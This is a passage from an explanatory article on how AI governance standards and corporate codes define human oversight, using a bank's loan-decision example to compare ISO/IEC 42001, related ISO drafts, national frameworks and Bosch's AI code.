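# Human-in-the-loop and retained human decision authority in organisational AI governance standards

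## What it means for a person to keep the decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check, change, stop or make decisions that involve an AI system. Many organisations commit to it in writing. The commitment may appear in a company's own code or in a management standard, which is a set of requirements for how an organisation is run. Some laws also require human oversight. An oversight clause is a provision that reserves a decision to a person or gives a person power to check, change or stop it.

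A bank might use an AI system to assess applications for personal loans. For one application, the system estimates how likely the applicant is to repay and recommends refusal. The oversight clause in the bank's lending policy says that a human decides, but at least six quite different arrangements would satisfy that wording.

### Six meanings of "a human decides"

The human may have decided beforehand. A credit committee, for example, sets the score below which the bank refuses a loan and the facts the system may not use. The system then applies both to thousands of applicants the committee never hears about. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which sorts human roles by what they cause, counts this as a form of control as long as the people who set the rules can inspect the live system and revise the rules. Its example is emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens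 too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can still adjust the distance at which the brakes trigger.

A loan officer may approve each case, so that no refusal goes out until she confirms it. Or refusals may go out automatically while a supervisor monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux would call the loan officer a gate and the supervisor a switch. They cite a long-standing scale of automation that places these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the person does nothing, the applicant is left waiting at level 5 but is refused the loan at level 6. A supervisor who only reads the log once a week has even less power, because he can change later decisions but not the ones that have already taken effect.

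With an appeal, a person first looks at the file after the system has refused the application and the applicant has complained. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes laws that let someone who has received a fully automated decision ask for a human to inspect it and consider changing it. Human review therefore depends on the applicant knowing about this right and using it.

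An executive may have the power to switch the system off, or to let it handle small loans but not mortgages, without ever seeing an application. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) distinguishes a "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker who oversees individual decisions, from a "strategic decision-maker", who sets values and makes long-term choices. The bank's clause does not specify which of these people it means.

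Keeping the decision may also mean only that a person answers for the result. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), an essay on governing algorithms, gives this as one reason for having a human in an automated process, because a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. That incentive does little good if the person cannot prevent the mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight structures that give people responsibility without agency and so create an illusion of human control.

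The bank could adopt all these arrangements except case-by-case approval and still refuse an applicant whose file nobody has read. Even if it added that step, the officer might approve the refusal without reading the file.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Writers on AI governance usually reduce all this to three labels, which also appear in company codes such as that of the German engineering group Bosch. With a human in the loop, a person must act, usually by approving, before an AI output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and for what the organisation uses an AI system. The loan officer who approves each refusal is in the loop, the supervisor at the screen is on the loop, and the executive who can withdraw the system is in command. Rule-setting, appeals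 and accountability do not fit consistently under any of the three labels.

Those definitions are common, but sources do not use them consistently, and Baum and Laux call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". Much European usage goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an advisory panel called the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The passage on *Human Agency and Oversight* defines "in the loop" as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", and adds that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Because this definition requires only the ability to intervene, someone who can review each loan decision but does not have to would be in the loop under it and on the loop under the definition above. The group's definition of "on the loop" also includes intervention during the design cycle, which would cover the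 credit committee.

Other texts blur the labels further. In *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), the example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. The example of a human in the loop is a researcher who reviews the system's choice of trial participants. The two cases seem to differ only in subject matter. Computer scientists can use the labels even more loosely. *Society-in-the-Loop* counts anyone who marks an email as spam as a human in the loop, because the click helps train the filter.

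Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, see little use for the loop metaphor in decisions of this kind. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving her information, normally without expecting her to act, whereas a control loop in engineering carries instructions back to the machine. They argue that the phrase mixes these two meanings and lets a supplier suggest safety without explaining what the person does. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it doesn't undermine Baum and Laux's causal test, which is to ask what would happen to the loan if the person did nothing. That test can be applied to any clause, whatever its wording.

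What it means for a person to keep the decision may soon change in many workplaces. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, spoke of releasing the human "incrementally" as confidence in the system grows.

### Formal and real authority

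Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, from real authority, the effective control over the outcome. Real authority tends to lie with whoever has the information and the time. The loan officer has formal authority over every refusal. But if she has ninety seconds per file, sees a score without the reasons for it, and must write a justification whenever she disagrees, the system's recommendation will usually stand. Most of the real authority then lies with the people who built and configured the system.

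*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool listed in an algorithm register, where public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. The register describes Avola as decision support for benefits caseworkers, who have the final say. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers or their managers may come to see Avola as simply implementing the law. A citizen may then wrongly lose a benefit even though somebody had the right to intervene. This scenario comes from a risk analysis rather than a record of real cases, but it shows how caseworkers could lose real authority over decisions while keeping their formal powers.

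The scenario depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. An officer shows this bias by accepting a wrong refusal, or by missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

An override is a person's replacement or rejection of an AI output, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that people override. If the bank's officers review 1,000 recommendations and change 50, the rate is 5 per cent. The rate is easy to collect, but on its own it is weak evidence of whether the officers have real authority. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong. The rate would be 5 per cent whether officers changed exactly those 50, removing every error, or changed 50 sound ones, doubling the number of errors. A rate near zero may reflect an excellent system or officers who have stopped checking. To tell which, the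 bank must know which recommendations were wrong. It seldom finds this out for refused loans, because it cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a human in the loop came from engineering. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer, used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a computer runs a physical process by itself, while a person programs the computer from time to time and continually receives information from it. Wilson and colleagues reproduce a drawing by Sheridan and his co-workers, possibly one of the earliest of its kind, that shows a machine's circuit of sensors and motors extended to pass through a human. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that several traditions have since merged. Aviation contributed the operator who prevents unintended harm, the debate on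 autonomous weapons contributed the person who authorises a grave act, and machine learning contributed the user whose responses help to train the system.

Doubts about supervisory control are nearly as old as the term. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that by an irony she meant a solution that increases the problem it should reduce. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which come down to monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner when he has to take over, just when the process is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual. His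 knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her more serious objection is that operators are asked to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do, weighing more factors at greater speed. They cannot follow its steps in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first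 place, they have no sound basis for doing so. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that where a person must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. The most successful systems may also need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

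This applies only partly to the loan officer. A loan application can wait, and Bainbridge herself thought that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". An officer who has an afternoon for each file avoids much of the difficulty, but the bank then loses most of the time savings it bought the system for.

Another argument for keeping the human is accountability. A page reportedly from IBM staff training in 1979 has the line "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first appeared online in February 2017. The person who posted it lost the original in a flood in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy, so the page is weak evidence of what IBM taught in 1979. IBM's website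 now quotes the line at the start of Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*, which asks whether companies still need a human in the loop. A consultant whom Bonderud interviewed treats AI lending as fairly low stakes, with a borrower's default as the worst case, and leaves out the applicant whom the bank refuses by mistake.

The European guidelines of 2019 made oversight part of official policy. After receiving more than 500 comments on its draft, the expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with human agency and oversight first. In July 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work).

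### Values, standards, laws and certificates

Policy documents on AI often describe their aim as "human-centric", which readers can easily confuse with human-centred design. "Human-centric" usually expresses the value that human interests come first. Human-centred design is a process in which designers study the needs, abilities and limits of users and build around them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends that process to a system's whole life, from requirements and development to use and governance. Neither term guarantees that a person keeps the decision. The bank could watch its loan officers work, learn that they misread the score and redesign the screen, but later let the system refuse applicants on its own. It could also profess human-centric values while giving its officers a screen that only lets them confirm the system's output.

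A management system standard covers an organisation's policies, roles, processes and records. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards for quality, information security and many other subjects, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates standards that contain requirements, with which an organisation can claim conformance, from those that offer only guidance. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as how accurate a credit model must be. A law binds an organisation whether or not it has signed up, while a standard of either kind is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, targets individual AI systems, while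 ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on organisational practices.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, describes how an outside body audits an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 in two stages, issues a certificate if the management system conforms, and returns for periodic surveillance. *What is certification*, by IAF, the international association for accreditation, describes separate certificates for products and for people, the latter confirming that an individual has the necessary knowledge and skills. A management system certificate, which covers neither, gives a customer grounds to believe that the bank has rules about who decides and generally follows them. The auditor need not have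 tested whether the credit model is accurate, or whether the officer who confirmed particular refusals had read the files.

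## What international AI management standards require

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require organisations to reserve individual decisions to a person, so a certified bank need not have a person decide each loan to meet the standard. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An organisation that does not meet a "shall" has a nonconformity and must correct it, but it may ignore a "can" without giving a reason. The phrase "human oversight" appears only in Annex B, which gives guidance, and always with "should" or "can".

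ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is still in its first edition. Countries adopt it without changing the requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical apart from a national foreword. In March 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard "without any modification", so certificates issued in India and Europe rest on the same clauses.

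### ISO/IEC 42001 from policy to sign-off

The bank first decides what its management system covers. It may include lending but leave out the software that ranks job applicants, for example. It must also consider what each AI system is for and identify its own role, such as whether it developed the credit model or only uses it.

Top management must then establish an AI policy. Clause 5.2 requires the policy to suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. The policy does not have to mention human decisions. If the bank's policy does, that statement has some force, because clause 9.2 requires the bank to audit itself against "the organization's own requirements" as well as those of the standard. If the bank promises a human decision on every refusal but sends some refusals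 automatically, it has a nonconformity. A competitor that runs the same system without making that promise does not have one, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep such promises vague.

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for "relevant roles", but it names only two tasks that must be assigned: ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting on the system's performance. Neither task includes authority over individual decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The guidance annex lists human oversight as one of twelve areas that "can require defined roles", along with others such as security and supplier relationships.

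The bank next assesses risk. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, then analyses the possible consequences for the bank, individuals and society, and how likely each one is. The analysis therefore has to cover applicants whom the system wrongly refuses, but the bank decides how many such refusals it will tolerate.

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate impact assessment, which covers only consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The bank must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. The guidance recommends asking whether a system affects people's "legal position or life opportunities", and gives access to loans as one example of a societal impact. It also suggests recording humans' role, including the "human oversight capabilities, processes and tools" available to avoid harm. An assessor who finds that a wrong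 refusal could lead to a family losing its home has a strong argument for human review, but the bank may respond in another way, such as by improving the model or lowering the score at which it refuses.

The bank then chooses controls, which ISO/IEC 42001 defines as measures that maintain or modify risk. A note to the definition adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Having a loan officer check refusals would be a control, so it too may not work as intended. Under clause 6.1.3 the bank works out which controls it needs and compares its list with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. It may add controls of its own and, according to the opening of Annex A, does not have to use all 38.

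The outcome is the Statement of Applicability, in which the bank lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and excluded. Reasons for excluding a control include that the risk assessment does not show a need for it and that no external requirement calls for it. The bank can exclude a control altogether or only for a particular AI system.

The standard requires a human decision only after all these steps. Designated management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the risks that remain, and top management must review the whole management system at planned intervals. An auditor can ask to see these decisions. But the people who make them set rules in advance or decide whether to use the AI system, and they may never see an application.

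### What the annexes say about human reviewers

Three controls in Annex A concern the use of AI systems. A.9.2 requires an organisation to define and document processes for responsible use, and A.9.3 requires it to identify and document objectives for that use. Under A.9.4, it must ensure that people use the system according to its intended uses and documentation. None of the three mentions a human reviewer, but A.9.4 can make human review compulsory indirectly. If the supplier's instructions for a credit model state that an officer must confirm each refusal, a bank that applies A.9.4 must have an officer do so. The supplier's manual may therefore have more influence over who decides than the bank's own AI policy.

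The passage on reviewers is in B.9.3, the guidance that accompanies A.9.3. In the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, an organisation "should determine" at which stages of a system's life it will incorporate objectives for "meaningful human oversight". Six examples follow under the words "This can include". The first is to have human reviewers check outputs, with "authority to override decisions made by the AI system". The others are:

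- providing human oversight where the system's instructions require it
- monitoring performance, including accuracy
- reporting concerns about outputs and their effects
- reporting concerns about changes in performance
- considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate.

The last of these goes furthest, since a bank that took it seriously might conclude that it should not automate refusals at all. As worded, though, it is only one of the things an organisation can do.

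The wording on training is stronger. People involved in oversight "should" receive training and should understand the system's documentation and their own duties. Clause 7.2 backs this recommendation with a requirement that the organisation determine what competence people need when their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have it and keep evidence. The bank does not have to appoint reviewers, but if it does, it must be able to show that they are competent.

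Other passages in Annex B bear on whether a reviewer could have real authority. The information an organisation gives to users can include "how and when to override the system". Plans for evaluating a system can include ways to check whether the people who make decisions from its outputs can interpret them adequately, which would help the loan officer who sees a score without reasons. The annex gives no guidance on how long a reviewer needs for a case or how many cases one person can handle. Its examples of what an event log can contain include the time of each use and any outputs outside the intended range, but not what the reviewer did with an output.

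Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to consider the guidance in Annex B when it implements its controls. The annex's status confuses many readers because its heading includes the word "normative", which ISO uses for parts of a document that belong to its requirements. Under the annex, organisations need not document or justify which parts of the guidance they include or leave out. So the bank has to give a reason for dropping control A.9.3, but if it keeps the control, it can do without reviewers and need not record why.

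The numbering also causes errors. Each control in Annex A shares its number with a passage in Annex B, and people who cite "9.3" may also mean clause 9.3, on management review. Even an official crosswalk from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which matches its AI framework to the final draft of 42001, contains labelling errors. One row labels B.3.2 "Management review inputs", but in the published standard B.3.2 covers AI roles and responsibilities, and the inputs to management review are in clause 9.3.2. Another row labels B.2.2, the guidance on AI policy, "Customers".

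Commercial guides sometimes also add content to the standard. Sprinto's vendor guide, *ISO 42001 human oversight*, calls for organisations to demonstrate in an audit whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, but the standard does not contain those labels. The guide also presents increasing human involvement with the potential for harm as compulsory. That is sound advice, and many auditors may well look for it, but the standard's introduction describes a risk-based approach as something organisations "can elect" to use.

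### Does certification require a human to take every final decision?

International AI management standards do not require a person to make each decision. Suppose a bank wants its AI system to decide every loan under €3,000 without an officer opening the file. The bank's AI policy commits it to fair lending and to obeying the law, but does not specify who makes lending decisions. In its impact assessment, the bank records that a wrong refusal usually delays a purchase and that most applicants can try another lender. It therefore rates the risk as acceptable if it tests the model every month and runs a complaints desk.

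The bank's Statement of Applicability includes A.9.2, A.9.3 and A.9.4. The bank implements them through a written lending procedure, an objective for fairness between groups of applicants and a check that staff use the model only for the loans it was built for. It does not have to explain why no loan officer reviews individual applications, because case-by-case review is a suggestion under A.9.3 and not a separate control. The head of lending approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. An auditor can verify each of these steps, and the bank can conform without anyone reading the applications.

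The bank could have to change this arrangement for several reasons. A law may require human involvement, as *Article 14* of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, and the bank's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The supplier's documentation may call for a human reviewer, or the bank may have promised one in its own policy. Its risk assessment may also show that automatic refusals exceed the limits it set, in which case it needs a further control, and human review is an obvious option. These obligations come from outside ISO/IEC 42001 or from the bank's own choices, but the standard requires the bank to identify them and act on them.

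The summary of the standard by ISMS-AC, a Japanese accreditation body, supports this reading. Its list of features that distinguish an AI management system from other management systems includes impact assessments, attention to the system's life cycle and defined practices for handling data. The list does not include human approval of decisions.

The introduction to 42001 refers to "the need to strike the appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation" and to choosing a level of control that fits each use. It imposes no requirements, so an organisation could not cite it to excuse a missing risk assessment, but it does support a bank that weighs the cost of reviewers against their benefit. The guidance on A.9.2 also lists cost, including the cost of monitoring and maintenance, as one consideration when an organisation decides whether to use a particular system.

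This flexibility is justified because the same standard has to serve both a hospital and a company that filters spam, and the spam-filtering company could not operate if a person had to confirm every output. However, a customer can learn very little from a certificate alone about who makes decisions. To find out, the customer can ask for the AI policy and the list of necessary controls, both of which the organisation has to make available to interested parties "as appropriate".

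### Boards, impact assessments and the transfer of control

The firmest statement about human responsibility in the ISO texts concerns company boards. *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (ISO/IEC 38507:2022) offers guidance to governing bodies. It makes them accountable for everything the organisation does and adds that "This accountability cannot be delegated." The accountability extends to decisions "made through the use of AI", so the guidance assumes that AI systems will make decisions. Board members should take responsibility themselves rather than attribute it to the system, and they can face penalties or removal if they neglect their duties.

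ISO/IEC 38507 does not require the board to take part in individual decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The choice of an AI system "should be a management decision" within guidance from the board. The standard defines oversight as monitoring how the organisation carries out its policies, which directors could do from quarterly reports. Among the new risks it lists is that instructions a colleague would understand, such as "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", are too imprecise for an AI system to execute correctly. Controls that a board designed for human staff may therefore fail when software takes over the work. ISO/IEC 38507 also warns of a growing gap between how fast learning systems change and how fast human compliance controls work. The remedies it lists include better AI skills on the board, more frequent reviews and stronger subcommittees.

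ISO/IEC 38507 also gives the example of work in which people must continuously watch for rare anomalies, as security guards do, and where an AI system can reduce error. This example raises doubts about relying on a human monitor, and it agrees with the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited.

Organisations can use ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), for the assessment step. It is also guidance, with an annex on using it alongside 42001. Its sections cover allocating responsibilities, setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and an approval process. A bank could use such a threshold to put mortgages in a stricter category than small loans. The approval is part of the impact assessment, so the approver decides about a type of use and leaves individual cases to whatever procedure follows.

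ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification for engineers, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It addresses whether an outside party can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to another party, and what resources the transfer takes. It also covers how to react to uncertainty during the handover, when Bainbridge thought operators would be least prepared. The party that takes over need not be a person. An AI Standards Hub entry on AI controllability describes a transfer between an AI system and "a human or another external agent". Separate software that halts the credit model when its refusals rise sharply would fit that description, so a system can be controllable without a person in control.

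### Two drafts on human oversight itself

Two further documents deal mainly with human oversight. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (42105, 2025) extends TS 8200 and applies to organisations of every type throughout a system's life. It defines its subject as "human control and monitoring of AI systems", making explicit the human role that TS 8200 leaves open. The draft went to a 12-week ballot on 24 November 2025, and the German public enquiry on it ended on 16 February 2026. According to its title and scope, the document offers only guidance, so even the final version would give auditors a source of good practice but no new requirement to certify against.

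CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the European draft, prEN 18229-3, as containing requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An earlier plan combined human oversight with logging and transparency in Part 1 (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2025), so older references to Part 1 may mean this draft.

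The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. In all three, a person can act while or after the system acts, but none involves approving each output before it takes effect. A separate section on remote biometric identification, meaning the recognition of people at a distance from features such as their faces, covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and the independence and competence of the reviewers. For these systems, the draft appears to require human review before an output takes effect. Another section covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the draft allows for some systems that act too fast for anyone to stop.

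Other headings in the draft address points that 42001 leaves out, including the time available to react, the overload of overseers, and four functions that a designated person may need: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. The draft treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it under separate headings. In April 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards to guide such compliance testing were still under development. A test for automation bias would be far more useful to an auditor than a training certificate. If a supplier had to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs, the results would be evidence about their real authority, whereas an override button is evidence only about their formal authority.

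The draft is not yet in force. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October, and the text may still change. An annex already maps its sections to the EU AI Act. This matters because once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, whoever follows the standard is presumed to conform with the corresponding legal requirements. Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give that standard this effect. The European standards bodies prepared a separate quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

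### National frameworks

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets out outcomes for organisations to reach. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for how people and AI work together. Map 2.2 calls for documentation of a system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output. NIST's crosswalk links both outcomes to B.9.3 of 42001, among other passages. Under Map 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. The assessment gives a conscientious organisation a reason to check whether its reviewers catch errors. However, these outcomes do not specify what kind of oversight to set up, so a bank could document that nobody reviews small loans and still satisfy their wording.

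*The 10 guardrails*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is more direct. Guardrail 5 tells organisations to "enable human control or intervention" to achieve meaningful human oversight across the life cycle. Guardrail 1 also includes a commitment to meaningful oversight, and guardrail 7 calls for a process through which affected people can challenge outcomes. The guardrails create no new legal duties, but an organisation that wants to adopt the standard fully has to adopt all ten, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets it exclude a control that its risk assessment does not support. An Australian bank claiming full adoption would therefore need some means of intervention, but it could still refuse applicants automatically, because guardrail 5 requires intervention mechanisms "as needed".

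The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also names over-reliance by end users as a key risk, and notes that it may change as users grow more familiar with a system. This is a reason to check reviewers again after a year as well as train them at the start. In October 2025 the department published simpler guidance that develops the guardrails into six practices, the last of which is to maintain human control.

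Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) sets out the choice most openly. It distinguishes a human in the loop, a human "over the loop" (more often called "on the loop"), and a human out of the loop, where the system decides and nobody can override it. Organisations choose among the three by considering how probable and how severe the possible harm is. An online shop might reasonably leave product recommendations entirely to the system. A bank would have to defend its choice for loans on the same two criteria, and an outsider could challenge its reasoning. That makes the framework more useful for the present question than a general demand for "appropriate" oversight, even though it is voluntary and allows some systems to run without oversight.

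In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. An agent at the bank might collect payslips, query a credit register, calculate a limit and write to the applicant. Having a person approve every step would remove most of the benefit, so the framework recommends checkpoints where the agent needs human approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. At the bank, a person could approve the refusal letter before it goes out but not the register query. The approver would be in the loop for only one of the four steps, and her decision would depend on information the agent had selected in the other three. The framework also acknowledges automation bias and recommends that organisations check whether human oversight remains effective over time.

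### What "human-centric" adds

In these texts, "human-centric" and "human-centred" seldom mean that anyone is given decision-making power. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says its guardrails support "human-centred AI deployment" through commitments to understand the organisation's AI systems, engage with stakeholders, assess risks and impacts, test, and adopt suitable controls. An organisation could meet all of these commitments without reserving any decision for a person.

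The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are similar and not legally binding. They call for respect for human rights and democratic values, and for safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner appropriate to the context. Oversight is therefore only an example of a safeguard, and how much of it an organisation needs depends on the context. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, first published in 2024 and also non-binding, make "human-centric" the first of ten common principles. This principle covers matters such as human dignity, individual autonomy, protection from manipulation and disinformation, and the inclusion of different kinds of users. A bank could do better on several of these while its AI system decided every loan.

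ISO 9241-210, the standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, is much more concrete. It requires designers to explicitly understand the users, their tasks and their surroundings, to involve users throughout, and to refine the design through evaluation by users. Following it would help the bank's loan officers, since a screen that shows reasons and makes disagreement easy gives them a better chance of using whatever authority the bank has left them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions ISO 9241-210 only as further reading, so a 42001 certificate does not imply that anyone applied it.

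Whether an auditor can check a human-centric clause depends on how the organisation applies it. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an audit as gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively against criteria. If the organisation only states "Our AI is human-centric", an auditor can check only that the statement exists. If it keeps records of user research or usability tests, an auditor can also check whether the designers acted on the findings. The bank can also turn the value into an objective, which clause 6.2 requires to be measurable "if practicable". For example, it might require that an officer has at least ten minutes for each proposed refusal and that an applicant can reach a person within two working days. An auditor could check both, and the ten-minute minimum would come closer to securing real authority than the word "human-centric" does in any of these texts.

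### The texts compared

| Document | Wording on human authority | Force | Who holds the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, main clauses | Management approves the risk treatment plan and accepts remaining risks | Binding on organisations that claim conformity | Designated management |
| Bureau of Indian Standards, 42001 Annex A | Processes, objectives and intended use; no mention of human oversight | Binding if the organisation selects the control; it must justify exclusions | Whoever the organisation or the system's documentation names |
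| Bureau of Indian Standards, 42001 Annex B | Oversight "can include" reviewers with authority to override; overseers "should" have training | The organisation must consider it but need not follow it | Reviewers, if the organisation appoints any |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Accountability "cannot be delegated" | Guidance | The governing body |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Thresholds for sensitive uses; approval process | Guidance | Whoever approves the impact assessment |
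| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Transfer of control away from the AI system | Voluntary technical specification | A human or another external agent |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | "Human control and monitoring" | Draft guidance; ballot opened November 2025 | Not fixed by its scope |
| DIN, prEN 18229-3 | Functions to disregard, override, reverse or reach a safe state | Draft; enquiry closed October 2026 | "Designated persons" |
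| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Define, assess and document human oversight | Voluntary | Roles that the organisation defines |
| Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, guardrail 5 | "Enable human control or intervention" | Voluntary; full adoption requires all ten guardrails | People whom the organisation appoints |
| Singapore, general framework | Human in, over or out of the loop | Voluntary | Depends on the probability and severity of harm |
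| Singapore, framework for agents | Human approval at checkpoints | Voluntary | The approver, for the chosen steps |
| ISO 9241-210 | Understand and involve users in design | Voluntary; requirements for those who claim conformity | Not addressed |
| OECD principles | Safeguards "such as" human agency and oversight | Non-binding | Not specified |
| Japan's business guidelines | "Human-centric" as the first principle | Non-binding | Not specified |

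## What companies write into their own AI codes

A company's own AI code can require more of it than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because an auditor checks a certified organisation against its own commitments as well as the standard. The extra requirements depend on the code's wording. Some codes reserve every decision for people, some reserve only the decisions with the most serious effects, and some give people only a way to stop the system.

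### Bosch and the "ultimate arbiter"

Bosch announced its code in February 2020 at its annual conference on connected products in Berlin. The press release, Bosch's *AI code of ethics*, states the maxim "Humans should be the ultimate arbiter of any AI-based decisions." Bosch wrote the code for staff who develop intelligent products, so its examples are machines such as parking assistants rather than lending or hiring systems. It planned to train 20,000 employees in AI over two years and to include the code in that training.

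The maxim covers any AI-based decision, but the list of principles in the same press release is narrower: "AI decisions that affect people should not be made without a human arbiter." A third sentence is weaker still, saying that AI should make no decisions about humans unless the process is subject to "some form of human oversight", which a weekly log review might satisfy. The Japanese version that Bosch published is firmer than any English wording except the maxim, since it states that humans must make the final judgement on AI decisions that affect people. A developer in Japan and one in Stuttgart could reasonably understand their duties differently.

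Bosch describes three approaches, using the familiar labels in its own way. With a human in command, AI is only an aid, for example in helping people classify objects. With a human in the loop, the system makes decisions by itself, but a person can override them at any time, as a driver can with a parking assistant. Under the more common definition, that driver would be on the loop. Bosch uses "on the loop" for technology such as emergency braking, where engineers define parameters during development and the system uses them to decide whether to brake. There is "no scope for human intervention" in the decision itself. Afterwards, the engineers test whether the system stayed within the parameters and adjust them if necessary.

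A code that required approval in each case would rule out automatic emergency braking, because the car would hit the obstacle before the driver could confirm. Baum and Laux, who use the same example, count revisable rules as a form of control.

An arbiter, though, normally decides particular cases, and no person decides whether a car should brake at a given moment. The later test doesn't supply that decision, because it compares the system's behaviour with the parameters, not with what a sensible driver would have wanted. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag could pass if the parameters allowed it. Bosch's engineers have both formal and real authority over the braking rule, but nobody has either kind over a particular act of braking. The maxim is therefore wrong as a description of emergency braking. "People set the rules and can revise them" would be accurate and still a substantial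 commitment.

Bosch's *In brief*, the short text of the code, leaves out the braking example and describes the on-the-loop approach differently. People define the parameters, the AI product takes the decisions, and anyone affected can appeal for a review. An appeal would suit a refused loan, which a bank can reverse, much better than a collision. Neither text makes delegation depend on a reason, such as a decision being too fast for a person. A product team could therefore put a decision that might wait a day into the same category as emergency braking. The short text does set one limit on what engineers may build into the parameters: Bosch will not allow any AI to subject people's lives to "some kind of trade-off".

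### Microsoft's Goal A5

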